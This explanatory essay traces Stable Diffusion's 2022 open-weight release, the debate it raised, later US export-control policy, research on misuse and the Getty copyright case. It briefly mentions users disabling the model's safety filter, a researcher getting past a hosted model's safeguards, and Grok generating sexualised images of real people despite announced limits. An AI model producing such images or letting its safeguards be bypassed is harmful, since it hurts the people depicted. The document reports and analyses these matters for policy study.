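# Stability AI's open release of Stable Diffusion and Representative Eshoo's 2022 letter

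## The August 2022 release and Mostaque's case for it

Stable Diffusion is a computer model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Researchers at a university laboratory in Munich and at the company Runway developed it, and Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied the computing power. On August 22, 2022, they released it online for anyone to download for free. Emad Mostaque, the former hedge fund manager who ran Stability, defended the release as a way to keep a few large companies from controlling AI. A month later, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the White House to act against such releases. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued over the images used to train the model, and Stability later moved from open release toward licensed products.

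In mid-2022 anyone who wanted a good image model had to go through its owner. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 by invitation and on its own servers. Midjourney took requests through a bot on the chat service Discord. Craiyon was free, but *Stable Diffusion* (2022), a blog post on davidyat.es, called it too simple for much beyond jokes. With hosted models like these, the user sends a request, the owner's computers make the picture, and the owner can refuse the request or close the account. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times (2022), noted that OpenAI refused DALL-E 2 requests for pictures of specific individuals or politically sensitive subjects such as Ukraine. Google did not release its model Imagen, which produced still more realistic results, citing "potential risks of misuse".

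### How the model fits on a home computer

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add random noise to a picture and have a neural network predict that noise. Once its predictions are good, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture remains. The results are good, but the method is slow because the network has to run dozens or hundreds of times in a row, each time over every pixel. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training the strongest such models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor.

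Their remedy, latent diffusion, starts from the observation that most of the data in a digital image records detail too fine to notice. They first train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image and a decoder network that restores it with hardly any visible loss. The compressed version is called the latent. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight. An image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each (786,432 numbers) becomes a latent of 64 × 64 positions with four values each (16,384 numbers), a 48-fold reduction.

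All the adding and removing of noise then happens on the latent. Write $z_t$ for a latent with $t$ steps' worth of noise in it, $\epsilon$ for that noise, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ for the caption $y$ after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. Training consists in making this quantity small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

The training loss is the average squared difference between the true noise and the network's prediction, $\epsilon_\theta$. The network uses the caption through cross-attention. At several layers, it compares each position in the latent with the words of the caption and draws most on the words that match best.

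To make a picture, the software starts with a latent filled with random noise. The network predicts the noise, and the software removes part of it. This repeats fifty times by default, and then the decoder turns the result into pixels in a single pass. Because the researchers left out the caption in a tenth of the later training, the network can predict the noise with or without a prompt. To exaggerate the prompt's effect, the software makes both predictions at each step, starts from the one without the prompt, and moves toward the other by 7.5 times the distance between them.

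Each of the fifty passes therefore handles a small array. The network is also small, with about 890 million weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* states that running it takes a total of 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming card had in 2022.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and an open release publishes them for download. Anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's involvement and can alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of images of one style or person. The compression mattered for politics as well as for speed, because few people could have run a model that needed a data centre, even if its weights were public.

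### Who released it, and on what terms

The partners released the model in stages. The news site ActuIA dates the first to August 10, when about a thousand researchers got access under terms that barred them from sharing the weights. Someone leaked the weights, and 4chan users were making images of naked people before the official public release on August 22. Within a week, Mostaque told Olson that developers in Russia had already replicated the model. From then on nobody could withdraw it, because there were copies on machines that neither Stability nor its partners controlled.

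The weights came with a new licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, whose text Esser (2022) published in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*. It grants everyone an irrevocable right to copy, alter and distribute the model, commercially or not, provided that they avoid a list of forbidden uses and bind their own users to the same restrictions. The list covers breaking any law, exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods or personal data to harm someone, harassment and discrimination. It also rules out medical advice, automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, and predictions of who will commit a crime. Users are responsible for whatever they generate. The licensors reserved a right to restrict violators "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how they could have enforced this against a copy on a private computer. They also advised against building products on the weights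 without further safety measures. The package included a safety classifier to filter out sexual images, but users could switch it off.

Stability's account of who had released Stable Diffusion changed over time. In August 2022 the company wrote that it was "our pleasure to announce the public release", and the press called the model Stability's. In March 2024 the company told a US government agency, in its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that the CompVis research group at LMU Munich had released version 1.0 and Runway version 1.5, and that Stability took over exclusive development only in late 2022.

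Records from the time mostly support the later account. Patrick Esser of Runway changed the licence, the copyright line names Robin Rombach and Esser, and the weights appeared on CompVis's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Even Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Esser and Rombach, then at LMU Munich, with leading the work. But the same announcement refers to training on "our" cluster of 4,000 A100 processors, and Stability ran the publicity. On this evidence, CompVis and Runway researchers built the model, CompVis published it, and Stability paid for the computing and put its name to the launch. Stability had a reason for its emphasis each time, since it was seeking investors in 2022 and defending lawsuits in 2024. Runway's release of version 1.5 that October led to a dispute between the two firms.

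The training images came through LAION, a German non-profit that Stability helped to fund. LAION-5B is a public index of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web, and it does not contain the images themselves. The researchers trained the model first on about two billion images with English captions, then on a subset of 170 million high-resolution images, and finally on images that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive. Illegal images were later found among LAION's links, and the claims by artists and Getty concern the same collection.

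The usual figure for the cost of training Stable Diffusion is $600,000. A host of the podcast No Priors (2023) put the main training run at 150,000 hours on A100 processors, which comes to $600,000 at about $4 an hour, a common cloud price at the time. Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022) says Mostaque spent the same sum of his own money "to build the computers for launch", which cannot be literally right, since a cluster of 4,000 such processors cost tens of millions of dollars. The profile also gives the cluster's running cost as $5 million a month, which works out to under $2 per processor per hour and perhaps $260,000 for the run. So $600,000 is a sound estimate of the market price of the final run, but it excludes salaries, failed experiments and the data.

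### The argument for letting go

Mostaque set out his reasons in interviews through the autumn and winter, most fully in Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, a podcast conversation of November 2022. He repeatedly argued that a company that hosts a model has the power to decide which pictures everyone may make, and that voters cannot remove it. He told Olson that he did not want control to lie with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". His best example came in January 2023, when OpenAI was blocking users in Ukraine. *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque* (Smith, 2023) reports his argument that if OpenAI had been the only supplier, a country under attack would have had no such tools. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made access difficult and that it was working to extend it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took Mostaque's side in *Text-to-Image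 Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, where he judged this manner of release closer to "open AI" than OpenAI's.

Mostaque was unelected too. He told Olson that several thousand developers and supporters had deliberated on Discord about when the release would be safe. Olson granted that this was something, but pointed out that democracy needs governance and that use of the model would now be "largely unpoliced". Stability AI also could not undo a foolish release, whereas OpenAI could lift a foolish ban the next week.

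Yet the release's irreversibility also gave his promise its worth. When Stability took sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0 that November, angry users accused it of becoming a gatekeeper itself, but they still had version 1. The release did not give users the means to train such a model from scratch. Mostaque admitted to Weights & Biases that Stability had "a lot of control over GPU access" (the supply of processors) and said this should change.

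Mostaque also stood to gain from openness. In the summer of 2022 he was meeting the largest venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, according to Fortune (2024). In October Stability raised $101 million from Coatue, Lightspeed and others, and SiliconANGLE (2024) puts its valuation that year at more than $1 billion. Mostaque acknowledged the connection, calling open models "a great business model". Stability would give away the base model, let others build on it, and charge for a hosted service and custom versions. For a newcomer competing with OpenAI and Google, that was about the cheapest way to find users. He assured Smith that the investors brought "no commercialisation pressure". The profit motive does not refute his argument about gatekeepers, but because openness suited both his principles and his business in 2022, his conduct that year is poor evidence of what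 he would do once the two conflicted.

Mostaque argued most heatedly for giving poorer countries access. He liked to act out a conversation with a cautious Californian, who says that Indians should of course have the technology when it is safe and, when asked who decides that, answers "we do." He thought these answers were enough to discredit the Californian's position. His practical argument was that models small enough to run on local machines would let countries build their own versions in their own languages, without paying for each image or needing a foreign firm's permission.

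Mostaque's argument has considerable merit, though more because of what people could make from version 1 than because of version 1 itself. The model had learned mainly from English captions, and a graphics card with 7 gigabytes of memory is expensive in Malawi, where Mostaque was planning school tablets. But outsiders quickly reduced the requirements. By Mostaque's account, developers took three weeks to cut the memory needed for DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method, from 48 gigabytes to eight. They can't do that with a hosted model. Mostaque took a different approach in his own Indian venture. Stability took an exclusive licence to turn the film company Eros's Bollywood catalogue into new material, and he said that a music model built on it need not be open.

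Mostaque argued that responsibility for misuse lies with the person who commits it. He compared those who withhold models to religious authorities who forbid whatever might lead to sin. Laws against fraud and harassment and social networks' rules on posting already govern behaviour, he said, and he considered behaviour the right target. He added that the tools for fakery already existed, since the free face-swapping program DeepFaceLab had been available for years and hostile states had all the processors they needed. He also said that OpenAI had once withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous, others had then published similar models, and "the world hasn't ended". According to Mostaque, 4chan had had Stable Diffusion for ten weeks and had produced little except nightmares.

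This argument is about marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds to what existing tools and hosted models already make possible. It works well against the fear of hostile states, which could train their own models, but much less well for a schoolboy or a jealous former partner who had been held back by the effort and skill required. As Olson pointed out at the time, Photoshop might produce a better fake of a politician, but Stable Diffusion was free, took far less skill, and let the user try again until something looked convincing. Ten weeks of activity on 4chan is also thin evidence, and the nude images of August already counted against the argument.

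The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that Stability's hosted service, DreamStudio, restricted prompts for sexual and violent images, while the downloadable model would have no such limits. Mostaque explained that there was "a different bar for a private implementation". So the company thought filtering was worth doing wherever it could enforce it, but for the open version it relied on a licence it had no way to police, and Eshoo objected to that loss of control.

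Mostaque conceded that he was troubled by one case, in which someone fine-tuned a model on a living artist's style and published it under the artist's name without the artist's involvement. The name was removed after discussion. Peer pressure worked in that case because the person responsible was visible and willing to listen, which should not be expected of a harasser.

His last main argument was that openness makes AI safer. "When they're open, everyone can check it", he said in November 2022. His company repeated the argument in May 2023 in a written statement to a Senate judiciary subcommittee (Stability AI, 2023). It argued that outsiders can "look under the hood" of an open model, measure its performance, find its risks and build safeguards, whereas the public must trust the developer of a closed model. It also argued that openness benefits competition and helps banks and hospitals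 that want to adapt a model without sending their data to a supplier.

This argument soon gained some support. Within three weeks of the release, the blogger Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison had built a tool for searching a small part of the training data. Axios' *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022) reports that they found what appeared to be a considerable amount of copyrighted work by artists who did not know it had been used. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for DALL-E 2. However, version 1 of Stable Diffusion was not fully transparent. Its text encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI had published without disclosing the training data, and Stability replaced it in version 2.0 partly for that reason.

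When someone finds a fault in ordinary open-source software, the maintainers issue a fix and users install it because the fault endangers them. But someone who wants to use a model for abuse has no reason to install a safer version. Scrutiny of an open model can therefore improve the next one but do little about the copies already released. Much of that scrutiny would also have been possible without a public release, through a published data index and access for a thousand researchers. Mostaque's defenders could answer that the partners had tried limiting access to researchers on August 10, and the weights leaked.

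### Why he signed the call for a pause

In March 2023 Mostaque signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He reminded the Senate that few chief executives in the industry had signed it. Months earlier he had told Weights & Biases that "Big models are the issue" and that small ones in wide use were not, which helps explain how he could support a pause after the release of the previous August. In February he told No Priors that anyone training a model above a certain amount of computation should have to register it, as with technology that has military uses. He feared the most powerful systems, and in a BBC interview that Fortune (2023) reported in May, he described the worst case as an AI that "basically controls humanity".

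The Senate statement turned this into policy proposals. It recommended that cloud companies report very large training runs, and it acknowledged that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards", such as rules on information security. For a model, that mainly means protecting the weights, so Stability was in effect accepting that some models should not be released the way Stable Diffusion was.

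The position is consistent, and it also required little sacrifice from Mostaque. A pause would have stopped OpenAI and its closest rivals, while Stability was working on language models of up to 100 billion weights, smaller than GPT-3. His reasons for drawing the line at size were less consistent. Asked why size should matter if small models are powerful too, he answered that nobody can check the big ones because they are not open. That is an objection to secrecy, and it would no longer apply to a giant model once its maker published it. He also admitted that small models might prove unsafe in combination. A computation threshold is aimed at systems that might escape human control, and would not have covered Stable Diffusion, which Olson used in its first week to make pictures of Boris Johnson dancing and of the Palace of Westminster on fire.

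## Eshoo's letter of September 2022 and the government's answer

In September 2022, Representative Anna Eshoo, a Democrat whose California district included part of Silicon Valley, wrote about Stable Diffusion to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, and Alondra Nelson, who was running the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Eshoo, a leader of the congressional AI Caucus, urged them to act against such "unsafe releases" with whatever powers they had, including export controls, which require permission to send certain goods, software or technical data abroad.

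Her office shortened Sullivan's title, National Security Advisor, to "NSA", but she did not write to the National Security Agency. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a reply by Ryan Khurana, dates her call to September 22. The letter may be some days older, because her next letter to the same two offices was a week old when she announced it.

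### What Eshoo argued

Eshoo first accused Stability of negligence, writing that it "knew or should have known" that people would misuse the model and "took no discernable steps" to prevent this before release, according to Vote Smart's copy of the letter. She wrote that the misuse started immediately, that chat room users posted generated photos of violently beaten Asian women, and that reports described 4chan threads of generated pornography, some of it showing real people.

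Eshoo's phrase "no discernable steps" is too strong, as she partly conceded later in the letter, acknowledging that the licence did not allow illegal content and that the package included a filter. Her better point was that anyone could get around the filter by changing the open code. She wrote that people had reportedly used the model to make images that DALL-E 2 blocks, including propaganda, violence, disinformation and pictures that might violate "corporate copyright". She did not mention the artists whose work was in the training data.

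Her best evidence that Stability had foreseen misuse was a Discord message in which Mostaque told users who wanted offensive or sexual images to "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released". He also told them which graphics cards would work. Eshoo described this as directions for misuse. The wording implies that he wrote before the public release, so he may have meant mainly to keep such material off the company's servers. The message does show that he expected people to make things at home that he would not allow on Stability's machines. But most sexual images are legal, and the message does not support her claim that he knew or should have known that illegal ones would probably follow.

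Eshoo's most serious claim had the least evidence. She thought it "both plausible and probable" that people had made pornographic images of real children and that this had created a market for them. She cited no case and explained that she could not, because the model ran on private computers and the extent of illegal use was therefore "unknowable". Her explanation is fair, and it equally weakens Mostaque's assurance that 4chan had produced little except nightmares, because he could not count what people made at home either.

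Citing press reports, she also wrote that Stability had released the model for "funding purposes", shortly after training it and while the company was in talks to raise capital. The talks were real, but the timing of the release is only circumstantial evidence of why the company released it. She concluded that nobody who openly releases an unsafe model should "benefit from their carelessness".

Eshoo commended Stability's aim of "democratizing access to AI" but offered a different way to achieve it, a national research cloud, for which her own legislation had commissioned a detailed plan. The government would supply researchers with computing power and other resources to build and test models. This would have helped university laboratories but done little for the hobbyists and small firms that Mostaque had in mind.

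Finally, she compared AI models to nuclear materials and information, which can produce both energy and "horrible atrocities". The United States already used export controls for technical data with both civilian and dangerous uses, so she urged the White House to look into using them for unsafe models and to brief her office on any further powers it needed. Nuclear materials are a poor comparison because uranium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, while anyone can copy a file of a few gigabytes for almost nothing. Secret weapons designs are a closer comparison, but secrecy protects a design only while few people have it.

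### Khurana's reply

Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, an image-generation company, so his employer had an interest in cheap models. In the reply, published on October 10, he argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses and that, unless a tool's maker intended the harm, the law should act after the fact and punish the people who break it. He put Stable Diffusion in the same class as Photoshop and iMovie. He wrote that few people want gatekeepers for the internet and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a good deal of offensive and pornographic material. He also pointed out that Stability offered a filtered hosted version, and that developers had built a "plethora" of products on it in less than two months.

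This is a good answer to much of Eshoo's list. Violent pictures, adult pornography and propaganda are mostly lawful in the United States, and a government that restricted a tool for making them would be regulating speech. But before anyone can be punished, the police have to learn of the crime and find the person, and Eshoo had already explained why they often would not. Khurana suggested that the same technology could help to detect and remove illicit images. That would help with images that circulate, but not with those that stay on a hard drive. Eshoo did not object to the filtered hosted service, only to the version without enforceable limits.

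Stability seems never to have answered Eshoo in public. The closest it came was a paper it sent to the Senate in May 2023, which defended open models in general. In *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*, Stability's announcement of that paper, Mostaque added that open models would help the United States keep "strategic leadership in critical AI capabilities". Officials of both parties later gave much the same reason for not restricting open models.

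### Whether export controls could have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports with both civilian and military uses. The regulations generally stop applying to software once it is published. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. That definition, which dates from 2016, was in force when the Stable Diffusion weights went online. The model's licence did not limit who could have a copy, though a lawyer might have argued that it was still a restriction because anyone passing the model on had to bind the next user to the list of forbidden uses.

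The regulation has exceptions. It still controls some encryption software after publication, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can turn directly into a gun. Commerce could in principle have added an exception for dangerous AI models, and this is the most sensible reading of what Eshoo wanted.

The exception could not have helped with Stable Diffusion, which people had been copying for a month. Commerce would also have needed legal authority over a model that a Munich laboratory had published and a London company had paid for. For later models, the exception would have amounted to a ban on domestic publication, because foreigners can also use a public download page. Even inside the United States, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein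 and Sharma, 2026) concludes that broad controls on open weights would effectively outlaw open publication and do great harm to American research.

The courts might have stopped such a rule anyway. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that kept him from publishing an encryption program. A federal court in California held in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. As Nobel and colleagues say, nobody knows whether judges would extend the protection to weights. Programmers read source code and discuss ideas in it, whereas nobody can read the hundreds of millions of numbers in an image model. But requiring a licence to post weights would restrain publication in advance, which American courts particularly dislike.

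### Studying open weights, then exempting them

The White House does not seem to have replied to Eshoo publicly either. In October 2022 the government did impose export controls meant to slow AI development abroad, but they covered advanced chips and the machines that make them.

That same month Eshoo wrote to the two offices again. DataGuidance's *USA*, a legal news item, dates the letter to October 18 and her announcement to October 25. She mentioned Stable Diffusion again and warned that someone could use a model built for drug discovery to design lethal molecules. Export controls suited this risk much better than the risk of offensive pictures, and federal policy later concentrated on dangers of this kind.

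In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the open release of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Stable Diffusion had fewer than one billion parameters, so it fell outside the definition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, handled the consultation and report, and received 332 comments.

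NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) considered restrictions, including export controls, and advised against them for the time being. The agency found too little evidence to say that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. Instead, it recommended that the government watch for specific dangers and test the best closed models, since open models would probably be able to do the same things later. The agency acknowledged that if the government waits, proof of a danger may arrive only after someone has built or released the model that poses it.

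The agency concluded that open models had raised the risk of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) beyond that from closed models and older tools, and it named Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example. Of Eshoo's claims, this was the one she had been least able to support. The agency was much less sure that open models made political fakes or disinformation worse, as she had also feared. It noted that people were making the abuse images with models far below the size threshold. Restrictions on the large models that the president had asked about would not have affected those smaller ones.

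In August 2024, weeks after the report, Eshoo joined seven other California Democrats in opposing SB 1047, a state bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons. In a letter to the Speaker of the state Assembly, posted by House Science Committee Democrats, the signers presented their views as the product of long work on federal AI law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state that was making progress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

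Her opposition to the California bill is compatible with the Stable Diffusion letter in one respect, because in 2022 she had asked for federal action over harms that she thought were already happening, while the bill dealt with much larger models and with disasters that had not occurred. Her opposition is harder to reconcile with her biosecurity letter, in which she had warned about such a disaster. Many opponents of the bill also feared that it would discourage open releases, whereas in 2022 she had wanted to discourage unsafe ones.

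In its last week, the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for companies from friendly countries. Stable Diffusion's main training run took 150,000 processor-hours at no more than 312 trillion operations per second, which comes to less than 2 × 10²³ operations, or about one six-hundredth of the threshold.

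BIS exempted published model weights of any size. It knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that, "for now", the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Small research groups could test them for safety, and small companies could build products on them, such as translation apps. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because there would be no reason to steal a model when a better one could be downloaded.

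The exemption created an odd incentive, because a company might need a licence to send its most advanced weights to one foreign customer but needed none to publish them worldwide. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the rule as largely symbolic for such reasons. BIS had warned that a terrorist group might gain permanent use of a model if its weights leaked even once, and publishing the weights gives everyone that access. The exemption made sense only while open models lagged well behind closed ones. Nobel and colleagues point to the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as signs that the gap might not last.

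Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole framework. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* records that President Trump had also repealed the 2023 order.

### From tolerance to promotion

In July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan called for government investment in open models and endorsed the National AI Research Resource, which grew out of the research cloud Eshoo had promoted in her letter. Nobel and colleagues found little actual support under way, and the sums under discussion had been modest. According to NTIA, a January 2023 request for the resource came to $2.6 billion over six years, while Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on processors in 2024 alone. These figures cast doubt on Khurana's 2022 claim that the era of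 "whoever owns the most compute wins at AI" was ending.

By August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the head of Nelson's former office, OSTP, was asking for the opposite of what Eshoo wanted. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that he wanted American companies to lead the world in open models and to sell them abroad. He added that Washington had been debating a ban a year earlier. If so, the Biden administration's own analysts had been on his side, since they had advised against restrictions in July 2024.

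Commerce did use export controls against AI models in June 2026, but those models were hosted. A researcher at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic, and officials feared that it could help with cyberattacks. On June 12 the department required a licence before foreigners could use Fable 5 or another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic responded by restricting access for all users, including Americans. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce let a list of trusted organisations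 use Mythos 5 two weeks later, and that Anthropic announced on June 30 that the controls had been lifted.

The controls took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on its own computers and could cut off access. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Eshoo had presented OpenAI's hosted model as the safer alternative to open release, but the export controls she had proposed turned out to work only on hosted models. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House raised this problem by asking Commerce whether open-weight models still in unrestricted public use had the same capability.

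Some politicians have also tried to keep foreign open models out, citing safety and national security. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI development from China's. Nobel and colleagues call it a "DeepSeek ban" and judge that it could hardly work, because only intrusive surveillance or censorship would let the government stop weights from spreading online. A condition in federal contracts would be more practical, since the government can check whether its own suppliers meet it.

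## The disputes over misuse and copyright

Eshoo wrote in 2022 that nobody could know how much illegal material people were making with Stable Diffusion on their own computers. That is still true of images that never leave a hard drive, but investigators have since counted illegal images in the training data, abuse images on the web, and downloadable models of real people.

### What investigators found

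David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online abuse, searched LAION-5B, the index from which the training images came. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), he compared its entries with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and used classifiers to find likely new ones. He found 3,226 entries that probably pointed to CSAM, roughly one in 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The count of 3,226 is a minimum, because many links had died and fingerprints match only images that someone has already reported. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version the following August, with 2,236 links removed.

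This finding concerns Stable Diffusion directly, but it does not show that the illegal entries gave the model its ability to generate abuse images. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but noted that a model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. Removing a few thousand links would therefore not have made the model safe. Thiel also urged websites to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, after copies had spread widely.

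The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, examined one dark-web forum for its 2023 report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*. Users had posted 20,254 AI-made images there in a month. The charity's analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. In January 2026 the charity reported that it had found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and that 65% of the 2025 videos belonged to the most severe legal category.

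The 2023 study discusses Stable Diffusion by name, and the charity has said that offenders favour models they can download and run privately. However, the charity's yearly totals do not separate the videos by model. The Stable Diffusion of 2022 makes only still images, so the jump in 2025 must come mostly from newer systems. The totals are good evidence that the harm is growing fast, but it is hard to tell from them how much any one release contributed.

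*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the clearest link between open weights and harm to identifiable people. It analysed the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site, and found almost 35,000 variants fine-tuned to depict particular real people. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these, 96% depicted women, and the targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The variants derived from Stable Diffusion and Flux, a later family of open models by a company that Rombach co-founded.

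Many model descriptions signalled a sexual purpose, though some people presumably wanted a celebrity's face for a harmless joke, and a download does not show that anyone made an image. Fine-tuning of this sort requires access to the weights. The model of a living artist's style that troubled Mostaque in 2022 was an early example of what became a large trade. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. The ban made new variants harder to find but could not affect those already on people's computers.

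### How much open release added

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned Mostaque's argument about existing tools into a procedure. An analyst first names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it would be without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then presents evidence that open models make the threat worse, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had not compared the risks with and without open models. For sexual images, however, evidence of added harm already existed.

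The procedure gives a fairly clear answer for fake nudes of private individuals. Older tools required skill that open models do not, and the main defences, such as reporting an image to a social network, work only once the image is circulating. The answer is much less clear for political propaganda, because people have always been able to spread convincing lies without good pictures.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that the added risk depends heavily on what developers do before release. They attribute most of the trouble to a few image models with open weights, pornography in their training data and weak safeguards, and they see the same pattern in open video models. This counts against treating all open releases alike, because a developer who removes sexual material before training gives up some control over the result, but much less than one who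 leaves it in.

Hosted models are safer than openly released ones only if their owners restrict them. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, often in public replies. xAI held the model's weights and could have refused every request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

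Grok had an owner that governments could pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On January 9 X began allowing only paying subscribers to make images in replies, and on January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The change was incomplete. Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the subjects did not consent, and it complied with 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second later that month.

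Grok makes the marginal risk of open models harder to measure. As long as a popular hosted service will digitally undress anyone on request, an open model adds little to what a harasser can already do. The open model's marginal risk rises again when the service tightens its rules, because people it turns away can use the open model instead. Eshoo was right that hosting lets the owner control how a model is used, but she assumed that the owner would want to. Researchers could estimate Grok's output because so much of it appeared on X, but nobody can produce a similar figure for Stable Diffusion.

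### Getty's case in London

Open release also matters in copyright law because copyright is national, and downloading a model brings its weights into the user's country. When someone in Britain uses a model hosted on a foreign server, the weights stay abroad and only the prompt and the picture cross the border.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers, sued Stability in London in January 2023, accusing the company of copying millions of Getty's pictures for training. Stability admitted that about 12.3 million items from Getty's sites were in LAION's English-language list. But the training had run on Amazon's servers abroad, and at the trial in June 2025 Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that any had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim over the model's output because Stability had blocked the prompts in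 question.

The remaining claim was secondary infringement, which means dealing in or importing an infringing copy that someone else made. Under British law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this test because training them involved copying pictures onto servers, which would have been unlawful in Britain without permission. It concluded that anyone who brought the weights into the country was importing an infringing copy, even though it accepted that they contained none of its photographs.

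On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Stability had argued that an "article" must be a physical object, but she agreed with Getty that an electronic copy in cloud storage can qualify, because a 1988 statute has to keep up with technology. She sided with Stability on the decisive point, that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. In a 2004 case brought by Sony, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held the copied data. The weights of Stable Diffusion had never held Getty's pictures, even briefly, and were the product of patterns learned in training. One expert pointed out that the images in LAION-5B fill about 220 terabytes, while the weights of version 1 fill 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less.

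The judge also said that if Getty had been right about the law, she would have found against Stability over version 2 and its successor, Stable Diffusion XL. Downloading the weights counted as importing them, and people in Britain had downloaded these versions, perhaps millions of times. Stability had distributed them and knew enough about the training data to be liable. In an internal chat in June 2022 that included Mostaque, participants had predicted "a ton of noise" about the use of copyrighted images. Stability would not have been liable for DreamStudio, its hosted service, on any reading of the law, because DreamStudio's users never receive the weights.

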